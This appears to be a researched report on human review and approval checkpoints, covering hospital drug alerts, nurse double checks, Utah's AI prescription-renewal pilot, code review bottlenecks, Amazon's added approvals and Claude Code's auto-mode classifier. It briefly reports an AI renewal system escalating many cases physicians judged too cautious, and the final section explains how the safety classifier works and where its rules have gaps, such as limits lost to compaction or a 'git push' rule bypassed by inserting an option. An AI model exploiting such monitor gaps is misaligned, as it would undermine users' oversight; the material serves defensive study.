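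The wholesaler's bank may therefore make part of the decision. A cautious bank could require the clerk to approve the agent's payments in the bank's own app. The agent could not alter what she sees there, but the app would have no information about the €12,400 order unless the wholesaler supplied it.

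## What have extra verification steps achieved in healthcare?

Hospitals have studied some of their verification steps more rigorously than banks have studied theirs, with mixed results. In one trial, a warning that was hard to bypass changed what doctors prescribed but delayed treatment for some patients. Having a second nurse check medicines seems to prevent fewer errors than hoped, and the second nurse seldom checks independently.

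### A nearly hard stop

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists used to phone any doctor who ordered both, but some doctors still prescribed them together.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a stronger warning. In August 2006, researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them resident physicians, into two groups. For one group, the ordering software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. For the other group, pharmacists continued to phone.

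Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only in two deliberately inconvenient ways. They could phone the pharmacy or state in the window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the other group, it happened in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) where the alert would have appeared. The comparison may overstate the alert's effect, since a pharmacist might not have phoned within ten minutes. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

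But the alert also delayed treatment. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it seemed obvious that the alert would work, and members worried about the patients who would not benefit from it.

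The trial included 2,000 clinicians, but the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about one patient in 13.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding. Suppose that for every 100 patients, such an alert keeps 40 from receiving the combination and delays necessary treatment for eight. If one delay in ten caused serious harm, the delays would seriously harm 0.8 patients per 100. The alert would then do more good than harm only if more than 2% of the 40 would otherwise have had an equally serious bleed.

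The message's wording may have contributed to the delays. Doctors adding the antibiotic saw how to get an urgent exception, but doctors adding warfarin saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first. Nothing on the screen suggested that they could still phone the pharmacist. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

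### Warnings that doctors can dismiss

Soft warnings cause less delay, but doctors dismiss most of them. Strom and Schinnar attribute this to "alert fatigue", the hospital version of approval fatigue.

Yet *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. This may be partly because journals prefer to publish successes. But warnings can also be useful even if doctors dismiss most of them. For example, if 100 of 1,000 warnings concern a real danger, and doctors act on 50 of those and dismiss the other 950, they override 95% of the warnings but still avoid half of the dangerous orders.

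The override rate is therefore as poor a guide as the acceptance rate for approval prompts. A hospital could lower it by switching off the 900 useless warnings, even if doctors still missed half of the dangerous orders. Switching them off would probably still be right, since doctors might then read the others. Strom described the interaction between warfarin and this antibiotic as one of very few that research has shown to matter. If that is right, software that warns about every known interaction will mostly interrupt doctors unnecessarily.

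Following a warning can also cause harm. One study in the review reported more surgical wound infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Counting how many doctors complied would not have revealed the problem, because shorter courses were the intended result.

### The second nurse

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the patient's chart without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals some of the answer, for example by saying, "This is 5 ml of morphine for bed six, isn't it?"

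In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent check for most medicines, and explained in detail, with a flow chart, how to do one. The nurses nearly always involved a colleague, but almost never independently:

| | Second check mandatory | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
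| Doses with an independent check | 36 | 7 |
| Doses with a primed check | 3,296 | 409 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete second check | 71 | 37 |

These error rates include every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, except lateness, and many of the errors were minor. The rates are higher in the first column partly because the hospital required the check for riskier medicines.

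Among doses that required the check, it made no detectable difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. Only 231 of those doses went without a complete check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also included just 36 independent checks, too few to test whether the policy would work if nurses followed it.

When second checks were optional, doses that received one had fewer errors, especially errors in the amount. Nurses may have asked for a check when they were unsure, and colleagues may pay more attention to a nurse who is unsure than to a routine request. Less experienced nurses did ask more often. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, which could explain some of the difference.

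Evidence from other hospitals is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses double-checked. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

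*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers who made that comparison doubted that it mattered clinically. Their error rates are also hundreds of times lower than those in the Sydney study, so the two studies must have counted very different things.

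A simulation with planted errors provides better evidence for having a second person check. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs who did not have to. The second check may have tripled the detection rate, but the numbers are small, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. This position is reasonable on the evidence so far, since a lack of good studies does not show that the checks fail. But nurses in Sydney carried out independent checks for 1% of the doses that required them.

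In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Selective checking may not be the cause. Units with no second check did not differ significantly from units that checked everything, which would be odd if more checking were the reason for fewer errors. A unit might also restrict its checks to dangerous drugs after a run of mistakes, or be better at noticing and reporting mistakes.

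*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and the feeling that the check is unnecessary as reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. In Sydney, each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. The review also notes that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent. Two signatures on a chart, like two logins on a payment, therefore don't prove that both people checked carefully.

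### Scanning a barcode

Barcode scanning can do some of this checking without a second nurse. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and software compares both with the order in the patient's record. If the patient or the drug does not match, the nurse sees a warning before giving the dose. Neither fatigue at the end of a night shift nor a colleague's opinion affects the software's comparison.

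*Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid while researchers recorded which planted hazards they noticed. Only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the record. Scanning is designed to catch mismatches like these. The staff also had a double-check list with seven items, but they typically completed only one.

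The same simulation included mistakes that a scan would miss. For example, 7% of participants injected a medicine that the patient should have swallowed, a mistake they could have made even after scanning the correct patient and drug. A scan also can't reveal that the doctor ordered the wrong drug, because the software treats the order as correct.

Barcode scanning has generally reduced errors in hospitals, but it depends on nurses using it as intended. If a wristband is torn or a scanner is slow, they may scan a copy of the patient's barcode stuck to a desk. The software then checks the medicine against that patient's record, even if the nurse is with a different patient. Nurses usually do this to save time, so hospitals that want reliable scans have to fix the scanners and wristbands as well as forbid the copies.

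### Doctors reviewing an AI's messages

Doctors have begun to review AI output the way the clerk reviews payments. Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft the replies. A doctor then edits the draft, sends it unchanged, or writes a new reply.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) on how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from one hospital system answered 18 simulated messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct about two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four.

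The catch rate of one third is well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, but errors were also much more common here, appearing in more than one draft in five. The reviewers were practising physicians working in their own field, and they had the whole text in front of them. Afterwards, 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The study had only twenty physicians, and nobody's health depended on their replies. The physicians also could not draw on what a doctor may remember about a real patient, such as a recent change of medicine. At work, though, doctors would answer between appointments and would probably see fewer errors among more drafts.

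*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the many that needed none, so staff had more text to look at and often no reason to send it. The low rate of use is therefore not evidence that they caught errors in the remaining drafts.

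AI drafts also save too little time to allow for much checking. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. A doctor who spends an extra half minute comparing the draft with the patient's record would have been quicker writing the reply herself. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, similarly says that mistakes can take up doctors' time. When a hospital introduces drafts to save time, its doctors therefore have a reason to skip the check that makes the drafts safe.

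### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which physicians review everything at first and less as evidence builds up. In January 2026, the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a US prescription network, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and decides whether a renewal fits the medical guidelines. It can renew a prescription for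 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

The contract sets out three stages of review:

| Stage | Decisions that physicians review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | All | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Next 1,000 patients | All | Afterwards |
| From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

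At every stage, the system must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is medically complicated or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see a label on each AI-generated renewal.

These exits matter more as review becomes lighter. In the first stage, a physician still reviews a case the AI has misjudged before the drug is ready. In the second, the physician may discover the mistake after the patient has taken the first pills. That is tolerable for many renewals, because the patient has usually taken the drug for months and running out can also be dangerous. But the list of drugs includes both vitamin C and the drugs apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

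The contract counts 250 patients across about 190 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug. The first stage could therefore go perfectly without a physician seeing how the system handles some of the riskier drugs. Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

Even for the list as a whole, 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the standard rule of three divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewals, that limit falls to about 0.24%.

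The last stage detects rare errors slowly. Suppose the system makes 1,000 renewals a month and five are wrong. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. The physician also has to recognise the error. Sampling blood thinners more heavily than vitamins would make sense.

### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others, which then went to a second physician. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations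 too cautious.

Applied to 100 requests, these percentages come to roughly the following:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this was too cautious | 9 |

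Doctronic's system erred on the side of caution, making far more unnecessary escalations than renewals that both physicians questioned. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI policy office as welcoming this caution and saying it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

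The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. Second physicians overruled about two thirds of the objections. If physicians differ that much, some second physicians would presumably also have objected to renewals that the first had approved.

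The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the AI did not find it, the physician would probably approve the renewal too. The primed checks on the Sydney wards had the same weakness. The Surescripts lookup helps because it does not depend on the patient's memory, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. A physician with the full record could disagree with the AI based on information that the AI did not have.

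Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has started an independent one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists no serious safety incidents and rates the risk from the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most. It also reports that there is no robust evidence of benefits yet.

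Utah's second pilot, with a company called Legion, has stricter conditions. It covers only renewals of psychiatric medicines for stable patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, before review becomes lighter. Doctronic's contract includes agreement as a measure but sets no minimum, and its 91% agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's thresholds. Legion's triggers for escalation are also more specific. They include pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania, which are easier to test for than "clinical complexity".

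However, a physician could meet a required agreement rate by approving everything without reading it. The state could test for this by adding a few fictitious patients with a dangerous combination of drugs. It would then measure whether the AI escalated those cases and whether physicians noticed when it did not.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason to continue the first stage, provided the physicians read what they approve, but it has little bearing on the later stages. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

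Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, raises a further problem she calls "scope creep". Once people have accepted an AI system, its developer may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. A new model or a longer list of drugs would make the first 250 reviews a poor guide to the next 250. To address this, the state could send the system back to the first stage after any major change.

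Doctronic was still in that stage seven months after the pilot began, so nobody yet knows how the lighter stages will work. Utah has expanded the programme anyway. By October 2026 it included pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### A stop with a way out

The wholesaler could learn most from the warfarin trial about its hold on payments to changed bank accounts, because the hold is specific and rare, like the warfarin alert. The clerk's check is also independent, unlike most of the Sydney nurses' checks, because she compares the account with the signed contract.

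But some holds will be mistakes. If the packaging supplier really has changed banks and refuses to deliver until it gets its €14,200, the clerk needs to reach someone who can release the payment the same day. The approval screen should give that person's name and number for every kind of hold, unlike the warfarin message, which explained only one of the two exceptions. That person should still phone the supplier before releasing the payment, because a fraudster would also say it was urgent.

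The Pennsylvania researchers found the delays because they looked for them every month. The wholesaler could also record how long each hold lasted, whether the payment was genuine, and whether a delivery stopped or a discount lapsed in the meantime. If forty genuine suppliers each waited three days because the only person who could release payments worked part-time, the company could keep the check and authorise a second person to release payments.

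## How much speed does friction cost?

A reviewer may take three minutes to read a request, but the agent may wait an hour for the reviewer to get to it. The request may also interrupt other work that the reviewer then has to resume. How much checkpoints slow a company down therefore depends heavily on how busy its reviewers are.

### Four costs of a review

For the wholesaler's average payment, a two-minute review costs €1 and prevents €6 of expected losses, a gain of €5. The €1 covers only the clerk's time on the review.

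Review also adds delay. Most invoices can wait a few hours without harm, but the wholesaler could lose the packaging supplier's €284 discount if a review is late.

A request that interrupts the clerk takes up time even after she has reviewed it. If she was reconciling the accounts, she has to find her place again. If that takes another two minutes, the gain per payment falls to €4. She could save most of this time by reviewing requests in two sessions a day, but then some payments would wait for hours.

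Software teams show signs of losing time this way. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers who use the company's tools for measuring engineering work. It tracks pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges them. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests each developer handled per day rose by 67%, and tasks that developers had to restart rose by 14%. These figures measure switches between tasks, not minutes lost, and reviews cause only some of the switches.

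Finally, people may give up on the work or move it to a route that nobody supervises. A sales manager who is tired of waiting might pay a supplier with a company card. If one payment in ten goes that way, the wholesaler gains €4 on only nine in ten, or an average of €3.60 per payment. The loss could be larger, because people are most tempted to avoid review when a payment is urgent, and fraudsters like to make their requests look urgent. It is also easy to overlook, because the approval log omits payments that bypass approval.

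A pause can also save time if it prevents enough rework. Well-placed checkpoints shortened tasks by about 14% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The wholesaler should therefore measure how many correct payments it completes in a day, rather than how quickly the agent produces payments.

### One reviewer, several agents

Suppose the wholesaler now runs several agents, and one clerk does nothing but review their requests. On average, a review takes three minutes and each agent sends a request every 15 minutes. Requests arrive at random times, and the clerk reviews them in order. Most reviews are short, but a few are long. While an agent waits for an answer, it works on other invoices, so it keeps sending requests at the same rate.

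Under these assumptions, a standard formula gives the average wait before the clerk starts on a request:

average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of her time spent on reviews. Three agents send 12 requests an hour, which take 36 minutes to review, so u is 0.6 and the wait is 3 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 4.5 minutes. A fourth agent raises u to 0.8 and the wait to 12 minutes. With a fifth, reviews fill the whole hour, so when several requests arrive together she has no spare time to catch up, and the queue tends to keep growing.

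The waits are much shorter if each agent stops until it gets an answer and sends its next request 15 minutes later on average:

| Agents | Average wait if agents carry on | Average wait if agents stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 4 | 12 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 5 | Keeps growing | 3.0 minutes |

A stopped agent can't add to the queue, but it also does no work. With five agents that stop this way, each is idle more than a quarter of the time.

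The waits in the middle column also depend on how much review times vary. They would halve if every review took exactly three minutes, and a few half-hour reviews would make them much longer.

If the four agents that carry on become twice as fast, they send 32 requests an hour, but the clerk can review only 20. Completed payments rise from 16 an hour to 20, and would stay at 20 even if the agents were ten times as fast. With agents at double speed, the queue grows by 12 requests an hour, so 96 payments are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day.

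Helping the clerk works better. If a review took two minutes, the four original agents would wait about 2.3 minutes instead of 12. If a second clerk shared the queue, they would wait about 35 seconds. But a clerk can also cut a review to two minutes by reading less, and a manager who looks only at the queue would mistake that for an improvement.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

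*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in software development. It applies the theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up one step does not raise total output if a slower step limits it. AI has made writing code much faster, but in many teams a person still has to review it.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed developers for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Of the respondents, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it made them more productive. Teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were less stable. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra checking of AI-generated code a "verification tax", and warns that when developers write code faster, it can pile up waiting for manual security reviews.

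Often one person saves time by using AI and another spends time checking its output. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes an analysis of 1,110 comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. An engineer can generate a huge code change quickly, but a colleague still has to check every line. Engineers also used much of the time they saved on writing code to check what the AI had written.

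Faros reports in *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* that as teams went from low to high AI use, the median time before a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%. The first figure mostly measures waiting, and the second probably mixes waiting with reading, so it doesn't show that reviewers read five times as carefully. Developers still completed 34% more tasks, so slower reviews did not cancel the gain in output, although bugs per developer rose by 54%.

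*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That increase is far too small to explain the delays Faros found. The number and size of the changes are more likely causes, since Faros also found that the average pull request had grown by 51%.

Other teams avoid the delay by skipping the review. Faros found that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review when AI use was high. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month studied. The agents' pull requests were also less likely to be reviewed, although that gap was narrowing. A short time to merge may therefore mean that reviewers are efficient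 or that nobody reviewed the code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. The results did not support the idea that using AI eliminates difficulties with the volume of reviews. AI may still help, since the people with the most to review could be the ones who use it most often.

These figures are all correlations. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Because AI use was rising, the second pair usually came later, so layoffs, bigger projects or new security rules could have caused some of the changes. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same. DORA relies on what people say about their own work. It concludes that good engineering practices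 protect a team from the worst effects, but Faros found the same decline in teams that had been strong before.

### Approval by outside boards

Many companies also send important software changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises 2019 findings that approval by such boards or by senior managers was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures. *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reached a similar conclusion from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

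DORA explains that teams facing a slow approval put more changes into each release, and a larger release does more damage if it goes wrong. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests.

A committee's meeting schedule adds to the delay. If a board meets once a week, a change that becomes ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average, even if the members need only five minutes to approve it. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, found that organisations using committees from several departments scored about 40% to 60% lower on delivery than those with very complex multi-step approvals.

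*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used firms' records as well as their opinions. It analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

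A high approval rate is a poor guide to whether a board is useful, just as it is for approval prompts. But a board that rejects nothing has approved everything that later failed. It could still help if teams prepare more carefully because they expect questions.

Firms rushed some of the usual checks for emergency changes, yet only 1.5% of these changes were recorded as causing a new incident. The FCA points out that an incident was often already open when a firm made an emergency change, so staff may not have recorded a new one. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the checks add little.

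Comparing companies with and without boards can also be misleading. Suppose one company has fragile old systems on which 10% of changes would fail, and its board cuts that to 6%. Another has modern systems, no board and a failure rate of 5%. The first company looks worse, even though its board prevents four failures in every 100 changes. This is a realistic worry because the FCA found more failures at firms with more old technology, and companies sometimes create a board in response to outages.

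The findings of the FCA's review only partly supported a lighter process. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer incidents, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. Firms that made more use of DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work together to release software quickly, had slightly more failures, although the sample was too small to be conclusive.

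### Amazon's "controlled friction"

DORA warns companies against adding approvals in response to outages. Amazon reportedly added some in March 2026, after a series of failures on its shopping site.

The *Financial Times* counted four serious incidents at Amazon in a single week. One lasted six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained to an outage tracker and that Amazon blamed a software deployment.

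In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, said the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also describes the rules as temporary, in place while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

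Some of this friction may have restored a check that Amazon was already supposed to have. According to the Business Insider report excerpted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some failures involved a two-person approval rule that was missing or bypassed. In other cases, undoing data corruption took hours.

Amazon disputes two parts of the press coverage, the first being the role of AI. The *Financial Times* reported that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents over several months, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than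 they should have.

The other dispute is about who must approve AI-assisted work. The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats this as fact. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial may be compatible with the reported 90-day rules, which apply to critical systems whether or not AI helped write the change.

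If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have applied to the wiki incident, because there was no AI-written code to review. A second engineer might have caught the mistake, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

Amazon has since revised its job guideline for engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced that the new version puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes it as emphasising results for customers over how much engineers use AI. But the guideline does not show whether the extra reviews prevented outages or how much they slowed engineers down.

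To find out, Amazon would have to compare outages and delivery times on the 335 systems before and during the reset, preferably alongside similar systems with no new rules. A fall in outages alone would be weak evidence, because Amazon acted after an unusually bad week and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway.

### Lowering the cost without dropping the review

DORA recommends smaller batches more often than any other remedy. Suppose the four agents that carry on while they wait split every request in two, and each half takes half as long to review. The clerk has the same amount of work, but the average wait falls from 12 minutes to six. However, if one of the original three minutes is spent opening the request and finding the right documents, each half takes two minutes, and the 32 requests an hour need 64 minutes of her time, which is more than she has. Small batches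 help only if starting a review is quick, and they can also hide a pattern, such as forty small payments to the same supplier.

Letting agents do other work while they wait reduces idle time, but as the queue example shows, it also creates more requests. It works best if the other work doesn't depend on the answer. An agent waiting for approval of a supplier's new bank account can keep matching invoices from other suppliers. But if it prepares ten payments to the new account and the clerk rejects the change, someone has to cancel all ten.

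An undo option reduces the damage from a mistake, so fewer actions need approval beforehand. If the wholesaler could recover 80% of the money from wrong payments, the expected loss on an average payment would fall from €10 to €2. The clerk's review would then save €1.20, which barely covers her time and does not cover the interruption. But someone has to notice the mistake in time to reverse it. Undoing a change can also be slow. In DORA's 2025 survey, only 21% of respondents said they generally restored service within an hour of a failed change, and over 40% needed at least a day.

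In a trial environment, the agent works on a copy, so nothing takes effect until someone has reviewed the result. The wholesaler could let the agent process a day's invoices on a copy of its accounts while the clerk does other work. She would then review the proposed changes in one session, with only one interruption and no agent waiting for her. But a copy can't reveal everything, such as whether a supplier will object to a payment, and a small test may miss what happens at full size, as it did with Summer Yue's inbox.

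Gradual release applies a change to a small part of the real work first. The FCA gives the example of a "canary" deployment, in which a new version of a program handles 10% of the traffic and the firm increases that share as it gains confidence. The wholesaler could try a new matching rule on ten of its two hundred daily invoices. If the rule gets every payment wrong, the company makes ten wrong payments instead of two hundred, provided someone checks those ten before extending the rule to the rest. If the rule fails on only one invoice in 200, ten invoices have about a 5% chance of including a failure, so the wholesaler would need to run the trial for several weeks before a clean result was good evidence that the rule works.

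## Can an automated check take the reviewer's place?

Software can shorten a reviewer's queue by answering most of the requests. Claude Code now does this by default in its auto mode, where a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. It is weaker at judging what the user has agreed to, and it cannot be held accountable for the result.

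### How auto mode works

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software applies the user's rules first, so a command she has banned never runs. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without any check. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search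 or made it up.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside the company, changing a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk and granting access rights. It also blocks the agent from merging a code change that no person has approved, so auto mode keeps at least one human checkpoint.

The user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the specific action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. Other blocks are absolute. The classifier should never approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider, even if the user asks, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own absolute blocks.

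Commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, normally skip the classifier and go to the user for approval. In a terminal, the software denies the command if the user does not respond within two minutes, so an unattended agent can carry on with other work.

Auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. If the classifier doesn't return a usable result, the software blocks the action.

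A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for her review before deploying. The classifier enforces these limits, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so compaction can erase them, as it erased Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold. Even a fixed rule can have gaps, since one that requires approval for commands beginning "git push" misses the same command with an option between "git" and "push".

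Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. Companies on the Enterprise plan and people using Claude through other firms' cloud services still had to turn it on.

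That changed in September. According to its change log, Anthropic extended the default to other providers on 25 September and, on 28 September, to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later on the individual and team plans, so the change now reaches people who don't write code.

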